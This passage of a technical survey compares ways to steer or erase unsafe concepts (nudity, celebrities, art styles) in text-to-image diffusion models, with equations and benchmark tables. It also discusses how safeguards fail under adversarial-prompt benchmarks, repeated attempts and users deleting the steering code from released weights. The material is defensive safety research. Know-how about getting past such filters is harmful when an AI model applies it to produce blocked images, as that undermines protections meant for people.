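*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains two small modules that run alongside a frozen U-Net. One finds the risky region and the other changes the image only there. The equations and figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which uses Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The detector learns a few vectors that stand for unsafe concepts such as nudity or violence. Cross-attention compares them with the activations at every image position and gives a rough map, $A_{\text{cross}}$, of where the concept is. The detector then multiplies this by a self-attention map, which records how closely each position is related to every other:

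$$M = A_{\text{cross}}\,A_{\text{self}}$$

A position that matches the unsafe vectors poorly can therefore still get a high risk value if it is closely related to positions that match them. To keep the map steady, each step combines the new map, weighted 70%, with the previous smoothed map, weighted 30%. A region that the detector finds for the first time gets 70% of the full strength at that step and 91% at the next.

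The second module computes an alternative cross-attention output $Z'$ from the same prompt, using its own key and value matrices. The layer then blends this with its original output $Z$, according to the smoothed map $\bar M$:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\bar M)\odot Z + \bar M \odot Z'$$

Suppose the original value at some position is 4 and the alternative is 1. With a risk of 0.9 the result is 1.3, and with a risk of 0.1 it is 3.7. If the detector misses part of the concept, that part hardly changes.

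Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method first used on language models, trains the second module on pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. It rewards the module for making the model better than a frozen copy at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one. The pairs need no outlines of the unsafe region, because the risk map is used only during generation. Training the detector requires outlines, but ten marked images per concept were enough in accuracy tests. Nobody specifies what should replace the unsafe content. In the sample pictures, a gun became a toy and a ghost became a snowman.

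The table gives results on I2P prompts. FID here appears to measure the distance from the unmodified model's images. Concept Replacer is the team's earlier method, which finds a concept and replaces it with a chosen substitute.

| Method | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 586 | (is the reference) | 31.65 |
| UCE | 182 | 14.82 | 31.32 |
| Concept Replacer | 126 | 17.88 | 30.68 |
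| MACE | 111 | 33.43 | 23.64 |
| SafeCtrl, whole image | 48 | 20.69 | 30.53 |
| SafeCtrl, risky region only | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 |

The last two rows use the same trained module, so comparing them isolates the effect of the risk map. Restricting the change to the risky region results in seven more detections, but the pictures stay much closer to the originals. On ordinary captions, where there is little to suppress, SafeCtrl has no clear advantage. Its FID is 15.18, compared with 15.15 for Concept Replacer and 14.87 for the untouched model.

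It is uncertain how well the detector outlines unsafe content, because no large collection of outlined unsafe images exists. Zhang and colleagues instead tested it on cars, faces and horses. The overlap with the true outline was 72% for cars, 78% for faces and 66% for horses, measured as the shared area divided by the area that either outline covers. The 2026 version also reports better resistance to adversarial prompts.

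### GLoCE: a gate at every patch

GLoCE, the method of Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sets everything from a few generated images and needs no training. To remove Elon Musk, it generates pictures of him and of "a person" and records the activations at each chosen layer. From these it computes the two averages, $\mu_{\text{tar}}$ and $\mu_{\text{map}}$, and the few directions in which each set varies most, $V_{\text{tar}}$ and $V_{\text{map}}$. An activation $x$ that belongs to the target then becomes

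$$x' = \eta\left[V_{\text{map}}V_{\text{map}}^{\top}\big(I - V_{\text{tar}}V_{\text{tar}}^{\top}\big)(x-\mu_{\text{tar}}) + \mu_{\text{map}}\right]$$

Read from the right, the formula subtracts the average Musk patch from this patch, removes the main Musk directions, keeps only what fits "a person", and adds the average for "a person". The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit is called low-rank because it involves only a few directions.

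Applied everywhere, this would damage other people's faces too. A gate therefore decides how much of $x'$ to use at each patch:

$$s(x) = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\alpha\big(\lVert V^{\top}(x-\beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma\big)\Big), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,x + s\,x'$$

Here $\beta$ is the average activation for a generic stand-in, "a celebrity", and $V$ holds the directions in which the target differs from it. GLoCE sets the threshold $\gamma$ using similar people whom the model should still draw. It averages the highest patch scores from their activations and adds a margin. The slope $\alpha$ is steep, so the gate works almost like an on/off switch.

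In a made-up example with $\beta = 0$, $V = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 4$, a patch at $(3, 1)$ scores 9, so the gate opens. A patch at $(1, 3)$ scores 1 and stays unchanged. The threshold keeps lookalikes unchanged, but it also leaves the target unchanged if its patches score no higher than theirs.

### Sparing similar concepts

Limiting the change to a region doesn't by itself protect similar concepts in other pictures. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) found that removing one dog breed with GLoCE made the model worse at drawing other breeds. Their method, NLCE, first collects neighbours of the target from Wikipedia titles, keeping those that are concrete, well known and visually similar. It then works in three stages.

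1. Weaken the target's directions in the text that enters cross-attention, and put back part of what the neighbours share with them.
2. Run the network once to find where the image still attends to the target's words, then run it again with that attention reduced.
3. Set the activations to zero wherever the remaining attention exceeds a threshold.

The first stage multiplies the key and value matrices by

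$$P = I - \beta P_{\text{tar}} + \gamma P_{\text{nbr}}P_{\text{tar}}$$

where $P_{\text{tar}}$ and $P_{\text{nbr}}$ project onto the directions of the target and its neighbours, giving more weight to the stronger directions. (These $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are strengths between 0 and 1, unrelated to GLoCE's.)

Suppose the target lies along $(1, 0)$ and a neighbour along $(0.8, 0.6)$, with $\beta = 1$ and every direction at full weight. Without the last term, the neighbour becomes $(0, 0.6)$, and its cosine similarity to the original vector is only 0.60. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes $(0.26, 0.79)$ and the similarity rises to 0.82. But the target, which would otherwise vanish, becomes $(0.32, 0.24)$, so about a third of it remains for the later stages to remove.

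In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the target. The second is the percentage in which it recognised what should remain: the other classes for flowers and dogs, or a second person named in the same prompt for celebrities.

| Removed | GLoCE: target / others | NLCE: target / others |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 32.0 / 78.9 | 0.0 / 82.1 |
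| Camellia | 92.0 / 78.6 | 12.0 / 84.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84.0 / 74.5 | 16.0 / 79.1 |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 28.0 / 73.6 | 0.0 / 75.9 |
| Ten flowers at once | 80.0 / 79.2 | 24.4 / 91.8 |
| Ten dog breeds at once | 78.0 / 78.3 | 26.8 / 91.9 |
| Anna Kendrick | 1.3 / 94.7 | 0.0 / 94.0 |
| Elon Musk | 0.7 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 93.3 |
| Bill Clinton | 0.0 / 95.3 | 1.3 / 96.7 |

The two methods are about equally good on celebrities, the task GLoCE was designed for. On flowers and dogs, GLoCE often fails to remove the target and also loses a fifth to a quarter of the other classes, which suggests that its gate can't separate such similar classes. However, Shi and colleagues ran GLoCE themselves, and different settings might have improved its results.

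NLCE still damages neighbouring concepts. When it removes one breed, the model also loses 21% to 24% of the others. Some weight-editing methods do much more damage when they remove a long list of concepts. MACE removed ten breeds almost completely, leaving 0.4%, but the model could then draw only 1.5% of the remaining breeds.

Nudity is harder for NLCE to remove. Shi and colleagues say that some remains in difficult cases at balanced settings. Raising $\beta$ and lowering $\gamma$ suppresses more of it but lowers image quality. Preparing and running the method for ten concepts took 530 seconds, compared with 6,951 for SPM, the slowest of the trained methods. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes LACE, a method with nearly the same three stages and the same aim of protecting neighbouring concepts.

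### Which prompts to leave alone

Surprisingly, the table shows that NLCE keeps more of the other breeds after removing ten breeds than after removing one. This is probably because NLCE uses a prompt gate when it has several targets. The gate checks each prompt for the targets' names and similar wording, and switches on only the edits that match. A prompt for an unrelated breed then mostly runs without steering. If this explanation is right, the gate protects related breeds better than the careful choice of directions does.

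A gate that matches the prompt against a concept can miss prompts that describe the concept without naming it, as EMMA's long descriptions do. SHIFT's gate relies on the text, whereas CASteer avoids this weakness by gating on the image's patches.

A region map can also be used to decide which prompts to act on, because an empty map means there is nothing to change. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) also ignores any region that spans the entire image, on the grounds that such a region usually means the detector has found no actual object. That seems reasonable for objects, but it would rule out suppressing an artist's style and might miss a close-up that fills the frame.

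Newer models can also receive the concept through an image. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* deals with systems that edit a reference image, which may be unsafe even when the prompt is harmless. Its method looks for risky patches as they emerge in the output and blocks unsafe information from reaching them, so it doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt.

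### When layout and style form

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined what can still change at each stage of a 50-step generation. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the start, middle and end, and labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active.

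These features predicted the layout surprisingly well from the very first step, when the model's estimate of the clean image still shows nothing recognisable. To test whether the features also control the layout, the team tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. For "An apple in a basket", they added the apple features' directions in the bottom-right quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To control style, they added one feature's direction at every position.

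| Stage | Moving objects | Changing style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | works | not the best stage |
| Middle | no longer works | works, and the layout stays |
| Late | no longer works | only small changes in texture |

The steps at which working methods act only partly agree with this. EGLOCE acts from roughly 20–30% to 60% of the way through the process. Safety-Guided Flow and SHIFT did at least as well acting only in the early steps as acting for longer. SteeringDiffusion, which strengthens a style, acts weakly at first and more strongly later, as the study would suggest. SafeCtrl is the exception, because it suppresses mainly in about the last fifth of the process, when the layout should already be fixed.

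SafeCtrl acts late because its detector, as Zhang and colleagues found, locates concepts poorly through most of the denoising and becomes reliable only near the end. Tinaz and colleagues' results suggest that earlier detection is possible, since the information is in the activations from the beginning. They trained a separate autoencoder for each stage, whereas SafeCtrl uses the same few vectors throughout. Training a detector for each stage might allow SafeCtrl to act earlier.

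Intervening late in denoising can still suppress nudity, perhaps because covering a body changes its surface but not the pose or scene. Deleting a whole person changes the layout, so it probably has to happen earlier.

Suppressing a concept may also require steering for more steps than adding one. Once the early steps have placed an apple in the corner, the later steps will normally keep it and add detail. But when the prompt asks for the unwanted concept, the prompt enters the network again at every step and can bring the concept back if steering stops too soon. A gated method also has to wait for evidence that the concept is present. Stopping early did no harm in Safety-Guided Flow and SHIFT, which is evidence against a general rule. A direct test would add and remove the same concept over the same steps, and none of these papers reports one.

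The best time to apply guidance may also vary by prompt. *SafeGuide* argues that unsafe content emerges at different stages for different prompts, so a fixed schedule is too strong for harmless prompts and too weak for harmful ones. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses when guidance peaks and how strong it is.

### Which layers make the choice

Another option is to restrict the change to certain layers. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a person". They generated images from these prompts and labelled them with a classifier. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to predict these labels. The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers, which relate image positions to one another, than after cross-attention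 layers, which bring in the text. Accuracy was highest near the middle of the U-Net.

The team then steered only two to four of the best self-attention layers, using each probe's weights as the steering vector. Steering began at step 15, when the probes were clearly better than chance. The goal was an even mix of genders, ages and races in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the table, fairness discrepancy is the distance between the actual mix and the target mix. For two genders and an even target, 0.564 corresponds to roughly a 90–10 split and 0.087 to roughly 56–44. FID compares the generated images with photographs of faces.

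| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID (gender / age / race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Selected layers, steering | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 122.1 / 114.9 / 116.9 |
| DiffLens (SAE features at the bottleneck) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 / 99.2 / 119.9 |

Steering a few layers removes most of the imbalance with little effect on quality. But DiffLens does better on gender and age, so intervening at the bottleneck is still competitive. The other methods' figures come from an earlier paper, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

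These results may not apply to suppressing a concept that the prompt names. Self-attention seems to matter most when the model has to fill a gap, whereas a named concept enters through the text, so the right component to change may be outside the denoising network. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* builds on evidence that early self-attention layers of the text encoder hold much of the information about visual attributes.

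### Too small or too large

Restricting an intervention too narrowly can make it ineffective. Zaleska and colleagues also fine-tuned only their selected layers, and the gender discrepancy fell only from 0.564 to 0.535. An earlier method that used broader fine-tuning reduced it to 0.050, but worsened FID from 120 to 161. Steering the selected layers worked far better than fine-tuning them, so the type of edit matters as well as its location.

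Visual autoregressive models draw an image at increasing resolutions instead of denoising it. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that editing 1% of sites cut nudity detections from 211 to 118. Editing 10% cut them to 59 but worsened FID from 29.3 to 32.1.

Too strong a push can also reduce the number of usable safe images. Kil and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion at four strengths and did not count images irrelevant to the prompt as successes. For sexual content, the success rate rose from 68.3% at the weakest setting to 78.3% at the strongest. For self-harm, it rose from 40.0% to 48.3% at the second setting, then fell to 23.3% at the strongest, so tuning the strength on sexual content alone would have selected the worst setting for self-harm.

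*Decoupled Safety Control* varies the type of intervention during generation. At each step, it estimates how strong the evidence of unsafe content is and how much that evidence overlaps with harmless parts of the prompt. It then suppresses the unsafe content fully, applies a milder correction that protects the harmless content, or returns to ordinary sampling.

Combining restrictions reduces side effects, but each restriction can also miss the concept. Suppose a prompt gate opens for 95% of unsafe prompts, and a region detector then finds the concept in 90% of those images. The method changes only 85.5% of the unsafe images. If the gate also opens for 5% of harmless prompts, and the detector marks a false region in 10% of those images, only 0.5% of harmless images change. An illustrator would probably accept those numbers, but a public service that has to block nearly all nudity would need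 either looser gates, which would damage more harmless images, or a filter to catch what the steering misses.

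## Choosing between steering and erasing the concept from the weights

Steering must be applied to every request, whereas concept erasure changes the model's weights once, before use. The main erasure methods differ in how they compute the change and how many concepts they can remove together.

### ESD: training a model on its own negative guidance

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, make a copy of the model and freeze the original. They then train the copy so that, given the name of the concept $c$, it predicts what the original would predict under negative guidance:

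$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \big(\hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\hat\epsilon_{c} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the copy's prediction, the other two predictions come from the frozen original, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The method, ESD, needs no image dataset because the copy generates its own partly denoised latents from the concept's name. Training takes 1,000 updates.

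In the earlier made-up example for classifier-free guidance, the noise prediction was 0.50 for an empty prompt and 0.35 for "a dog". With $\eta = 1$, ESD trains the copy to predict 0.65 for "a dog". If the prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance at $s = 3$ gives $0.50 + 3 \times (0.65 - 0.50) = 0.95$. The clean estimate is then 0.40, compared with 1.60 in the original model and 1.00 with an empty prompt. The prompt "a dog" now moves the image away from dogs, and ordinary guidance makes that shift three times as large.

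ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which suits removing nudity. On I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on filtered images using 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417.

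Stronger training damages more of the model. At $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. Objects are harder to remove cleanly than nudity. Erasing one of ten object classes reduced recognition of the target from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but also reduced recognition of the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. The loss has no term for preserving what the model should keep, a weakness that *CRCE* (2025) aims to fix.

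### UCE: solving for the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the training with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values for cross-attention. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices, $E$ the list of concepts to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. Each erased concept $c_i$ gets a substitute $c_i^*$, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The new matrix $W$ should treat $c_i$ as the old one treated the substitute, and leave the preserved concepts alone:

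$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_0 c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W_0 c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

According to *Empty SPACE* (2026), a third term in the objective helps with preservation and guarantees that the inverse exists.

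For example, suppose $W_0 = (2, 1)$, so that each concept produces one number. We want to erase $(1, 0)$ by changing its value from 2 to 0, and to preserve $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose value is also 2. The solution $W = (0, 2.5)$ meets both requirements exactly. But UCE can distort concepts that aren't listed for erasure or preservation. Here, the value of the unlisted concept $(0, 1)$ changes from 1 to 2.5.

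The edit takes less than a minute and can remove many concepts at once. The team erased different numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the unedited model, and FID barely changed. With 500 erased, the CLIP score dropped to 21.06 and FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40, probably because one matrix can't satisfy so many conflicting requirements.

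### MACE and SuPLoRA: many concepts at once

Editing the words that name a concept isn't enough to erase it, because the text encoder also spreads information about those words into the rest of the prompt. When *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-text marker, the model still drew a puppy. The paper's method removes up to 100 concepts in three stages.

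1. Solve a least-squares problem like UCE's, so that the other words in the prompt produce the keys and values they would have if a generic word replaced the target.
2. Train a separate LoRA for each concept on eight generated images. The training lowers the attention that the target's words receive in the region where the concept appears.
3. Merge all the LoRAs into the model with another least-squares solution.

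The second stage trains mostly on later denoising steps. When the model generates an image of the actor Paul Walker, the early steps produce a vague face that could belong to anyone, so changing those steps would also affect images of other people named Paul.

MACE still treats every concept separately. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as they erased more celebrities, the model got worse at drawing "a person" (*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*). Their successor method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group the targets under broader concepts, such as "bird" for macaws and bald eagles, and trains one LoRA per group.

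A LoRA stores the weight change as a product $AB$, where $B$ multiplies the input and $A$ maps the result to the output. SuPLoRA fixes $B$ at right angles to the main directions of the broader concept and trains only $A$. If "bird" lies along $(1, 0)$ and "macaw" along $(0.8, 0.6)$, then $B = (0, 1)$ gives 0 for "bird" and 0.6 for "macaw". Training $A$ can therefore change "macaw" without changing "bird". The final merge, which works like MACE's, preserves this protection only approximately.

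Tu and colleagues removed 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also tested CE-SDWV, a steering method that suppresses the concepts in the encoded prompt. The table's celebrity and object columns give the percentage of images that a classifier recognised, first for erased concepts and then for other concepts of the same kind.

| Method | Erased: celebrities / objects | Kept: celebrities / objects | Nudity detections | FID | Preparation, minutes |
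|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 7.6 | 59 | 34.59 | 2,166 |
| UCE | 9.9 / 7.8 | 73.6 / 47.9 | 163 | 18.51 | 218 |
| MACE | 6.3 / 9.2 | 78.5 / 50.6 | 158 | 18.36 | 20 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5 / 4.2 | 83.4 / 65.0 | 121 | 17.92 | 18 |
| CE-SDWV (steering) | 15.4 / 16.3 | 82.0 / 61.3 | 139 | 18.11 | 29 |

ESD was designed for one concept at a time, and it destroys nearly everything here. SuPLoRA best balances removing the targets with keeping other objects, but its lead in keeping other objects is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 61.5% instead of 65.0%. At 61.5%, it would be level with the steering method, which leaves more of the targets in place. The time for UCE is also hard to reconcile with the UCE paper's figure of less than a minute, so preparation times from different papers may not count the same work.

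### Damage to other concepts

The object test in UnlearnCanvas covers more methods of both kinds. Cassano and colleagues collected the percentages below. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that most affect the target, SPM adds small adapters to the network, and SEOT edits the encoded prompt.

| Method | What it changes | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | weights | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
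| UCE | weights | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SPM | weights, through adapters | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SalUn | weights | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SEOT | prompt embedding | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| SAeUron | activations | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| SAEmnesia | activations | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| G-SAE with patch replacement | activations | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 |

Whether a method changes the weights is a poor guide to how much else it damages. SalUn and ESD both fine-tune the model, yet SalUn keeps almost every other object and ESD loses nearly half. The steering methods vary just as widely in how often they remove the target. SAEmnesia looks better than SalUn at removal, but about half of its steered images have visible artifacts. Cassano and colleagues give no artifact rates for the methods that change the weights, so we can't tell from the table whether SAEmnesia or SalUn produces more usable images.

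UCE's poor retention also conflicts with its results in EMMA, where it kept 86% of even the most similar objects. The preserve list may explain part of the gap. Gandikota and colleagues used none in their object tests, and an operator who supplies a good one can expect less damage than this table shows.

The ESD paper compares erasure with early steering methods for removing artists' styles. In its study, 13 people saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Unedited Stable Diffusion scored 3.21. Negative prompts lowered this to 2.22, Safe Latent Diffusion to 2.00, and erasure with ESD-x to 1.12. The study predates the newer gated methods, which might narrow that gap.

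### Cost and control

An operator can switch steering off for one request, or use a different strength for each request. With ESD, each value of $\eta$ needs its own training run, and undoing the edit means reloading the original weights. Storing the edit as a LoRA gives some of this flexibility, as long as the operator doesn't merge it into the model's weights.

The computation needed to add a concept depends more on the method than on whether it edits the weights. UCE needs one calculation and CASteer a few minutes, while a sparse autoencoder is slow to train but then needs only a search for each new concept's features. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used 200 updates per concept for ESD-x, a fine-tuning method, but 2,000 for another fine-tuning method that also protects other concepts.

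Konovalova and colleagues argue that fine-tuning was practical for U-Nets with fewer than a billion parameters but requires too much compute for Flux, which has 12 billion. They add that ESD's loss is poorly suited to distilled models such as FLUX.1 [schnell], which run at a fixed guidance strength. Researchers have still adapted ESD to newer architectures. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that uses velocity predictions and also suppresses attention to the target's words.

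Erasing a concept from the weights doesn't slow image generation once the edit is finished. Adding a steering vector takes almost no extra time, while energy methods can make generation up to 2.6 times as slow. Erasure is better suited to a long list of concepts, because a steering method has to choose among its vectors for each prompt or combine them without steering too strongly. But erasing a long list can ruin related concepts, as MACE did with dog breeds.

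### Who runs the model

If a model is released publicly, anyone who downloads the weights can delete the steering code, so the provider controls steering only on its own service. This usually outweighs all of the considerations above. Lu and colleagues gave it as a reason for developing MACE, and Konovalova and colleagues say that SHIFT is meant for hosted services and complements changes to the weights.

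A concept erased from the weights stays erased when someone copies the file, although users may still recover it with the right inputs or further training. Erasure helps only if the original weights are unavailable, so erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 today does little to stop a determined user, who can download the unedited version.

Neither steering nor erasing a concept removes the influence of particular training images, so a model that no longer draws a person on request may still be influenced by that person's photographs. Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure from machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data, for example to comply with privacy law.

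### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

The mathematical difference between the two approaches is smaller than the practical one. UCE's new keys can be written as

$$Wc = W_0c + (W - W_0)c$$

A hosted service could keep $W_0$ and add the second term to every key and value during generation. This would produce identical images but count as steering. Conversely, a developer can fold the ungated version of CASteer into the weights. So editing the weights doesn't necessarily remove any knowledge from the model.

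In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. It might change how the prompt guides the image so that the model avoids the concept, leaving most of the model's knowledge in place. Or it might destroy the concept, so that the model can hardly produce it under any guidance. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles.

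To see what the model draws instead of an erased concept, they edited it with increasing strength, generated 25 images per concept at each strength, and used CLIP to measure how far the results had moved from the original images. Two of the methods act against the concept directly. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing it, while the task vector method trains the model to get better at drawing it and then shifts the weights the opposite way. With both, the images moved steadily further from the originals and often settled on one replacement. With ESD, the movement levelled off and the images became varied, much like those from an empty prompt. ESD's loss should produce roughly this result, because it removes the prompt's pull towards the concept without specifying a replacement.

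Destroying the concept does more damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of images after UCE and 71.3% after ESD-x, but in only 60.4% after the task vector method and 52.2% after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also made the erased concept much harder to recover with optimised inputs, though this may be partly because the model became worse at generating images in general.

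The two categories don't separate the methods cleanly. The task vector method resisted optimised inputs well, but it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues also assign methods to the categories by their behaviour in these tests, so the labels summarise the results and don't independently explain them. Steering is always avoidance, because it leaves the weights unchanged. ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE also behaved like avoidance in most of the tests, so they are closer to steering than the word "erasure" suggests.

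### How much fine-tuning a fixed vector can replace

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (November 2026) asked a similar question about reinforcement learning, which trains an image model to score higher on a reward such as correctly spelled text. They took six image models that other teams had trained this way. For each one, they froze the version from before this training and added fixed vectors to the output of every block. The vectors depend only on the block, the denoising stage, whether they act on text or image, and whether the model is running with or without the prompt. They are the same for every prompt, image position and random seed.

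Meral and colleagues fitted the vectors so that the frozen model's velocity predictions matched those of the trained model, without using the reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA whose effect they reproduce. Across the six models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward improvement. When the team instead trained the vectors directly on two of the rewards, the gains were slightly larger than those from changing the weights.

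A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen network processes it together with the prompt. Suppose an image position gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text and the rest to other parts of the image. If its query is $q$ and every text key shifts by the same vector $\delta$, the new share $m'$ satisfies

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q^{\top}\delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

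If two positions both start at $m = 0.2$ and the exponent is $+1$ for one and $-1$ for the other, their shares become 0.40 and 0.08. In a U-Net's cross-attention, where image positions attend only to the text, the same shift to every key would cancel out, so this mechanism may not work in older models.

The study did not test erasure, and there is a reason to expect a different result. Better spelling or nicer pictures are welcome for every prompt, but erasure should change the images for only some prompts, which is why CASteer and SHIFT need gates. Fixed vectors also did less well when the original training had taught the model something new. When it had learned the faces of six fictional people, they recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. But suppression teaches the model nothing new, so fixed vectors might reproduce much of what ESD does. *FlowErase-RL*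 (2026) treats erasure as a reward to optimise, and fitting vectors to a model trained this way would directly test whether they can reproduce erasure.

The results also suggest that steering could work better with fitted vectors than with averaged differences in activations, which CASteer and SHIFT use. In Meral and colleagues' tests, fitted vectors recovered 94.4% of the improvement in text rendering, while averaged ones recovered only 21.5%. Fitting might remove concepts that averaged vectors only weaken, but it took up to 17 hours on a high-end graphics card, far longer than averaging over a few dozen prompt pairs.

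### Which method fits which job

These recommendations rest mostly on tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

| Situation | Method that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with a short list of targets that changes often | Gated steering vectors | Quick to prepare, easy to withdraw, and most harmless prompts stay unchanged |
| Hosted service with dozens of fixed targets | SuPLoRA or MACE | No extra time per image, and both merge many edits into one model |
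| Publishing the weights of a new model | Erasure, without releasing the original | Users can delete steering code |
| Illustrator who wants more or less of a style | Steering with adjustable strength | The user can change the strength for each image, and the same control can add the style |
| Removing one object while keeping similar ones | SalUn, or patch replacement guided by a sparse autoencoder | Best retention on UnlearnCanvas among methods that removed most targets |
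| Removing an artist's style when prompts name the artist | ESD-x | Strong removal in a human study, with an edit limited to the layers that read the prompt |
| Large or distilled transformer and a small budget | Steering vectors such as SHIFT's | Fine-tuning is expensive, and ESD's loss suits distilled models poorly |
| Blocking nudity on a public service | Erasure and steering together, with a filter | Adding EGLOCE to RECE, a method that edits the weights, cut Ring-A-Bell failures from ten images to two |
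| Legal request to remove the influence of someone's photographs | Machine unlearning or retraining | Suppressing a concept doesn't undo what the model learned from particular images |

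## How far these methods hold back harmful images

When Tan and colleagues used a vision-language model as the scorer, their energy method let nudity through on 7.8% of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, which is among the lowest failure rates for steering. That rate is for a single attempt, and someone who wants a forbidden image can try again.

### From one image to many attempts

If each attempt produces an unsafe image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe image in $n$ attempts is

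$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.078$ and $n = 10$, this is $1 - 0.922^{10} \approx 0.56$. The table applies the formula to four of Tan and colleagues' results.

| Test | Failure rate per image | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, SD 1.4 | 0.013 | 5% | 12% | 48% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, SD 1.4 | 0.078 | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| MMA-Diffusion, SD 1.4 | 0.115 | 39% | 71% | over 99% |
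| P4D, SD 3 with CLIP as scorer | 0.224 | 64% | 92% | over 99% |

To keep the chance of producing at least one harmful image in ten attempts below 1%, an operator would need a failure rate of about 0.001 per image. The measured rates are also uncertain. A rate of 0.078 is about 11 images out of 142, which is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 13%. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one harmful image would then be between 36% and 76%.

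Independence is only an approximation, because some prompts fail much more often than others. Suppose half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 15.6% of the time. The average is still 7.8%, but someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it ten times has a 41% chance of getting a harmful image, instead of 56%. In the extreme case, where 7.8% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, repeating a prompt doesn't help. But a persistent user who sees each result and changes the wording can do better than the formula predicts.

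An operator can estimate how many unsafe images to expect without assuming independence. If a service receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, a failure rate of 0.078 means about 78 unsafe images a day. Halving the share of such requests would reduce that number as much as halving the failure rate.

### Testing that adapts to the safeguard

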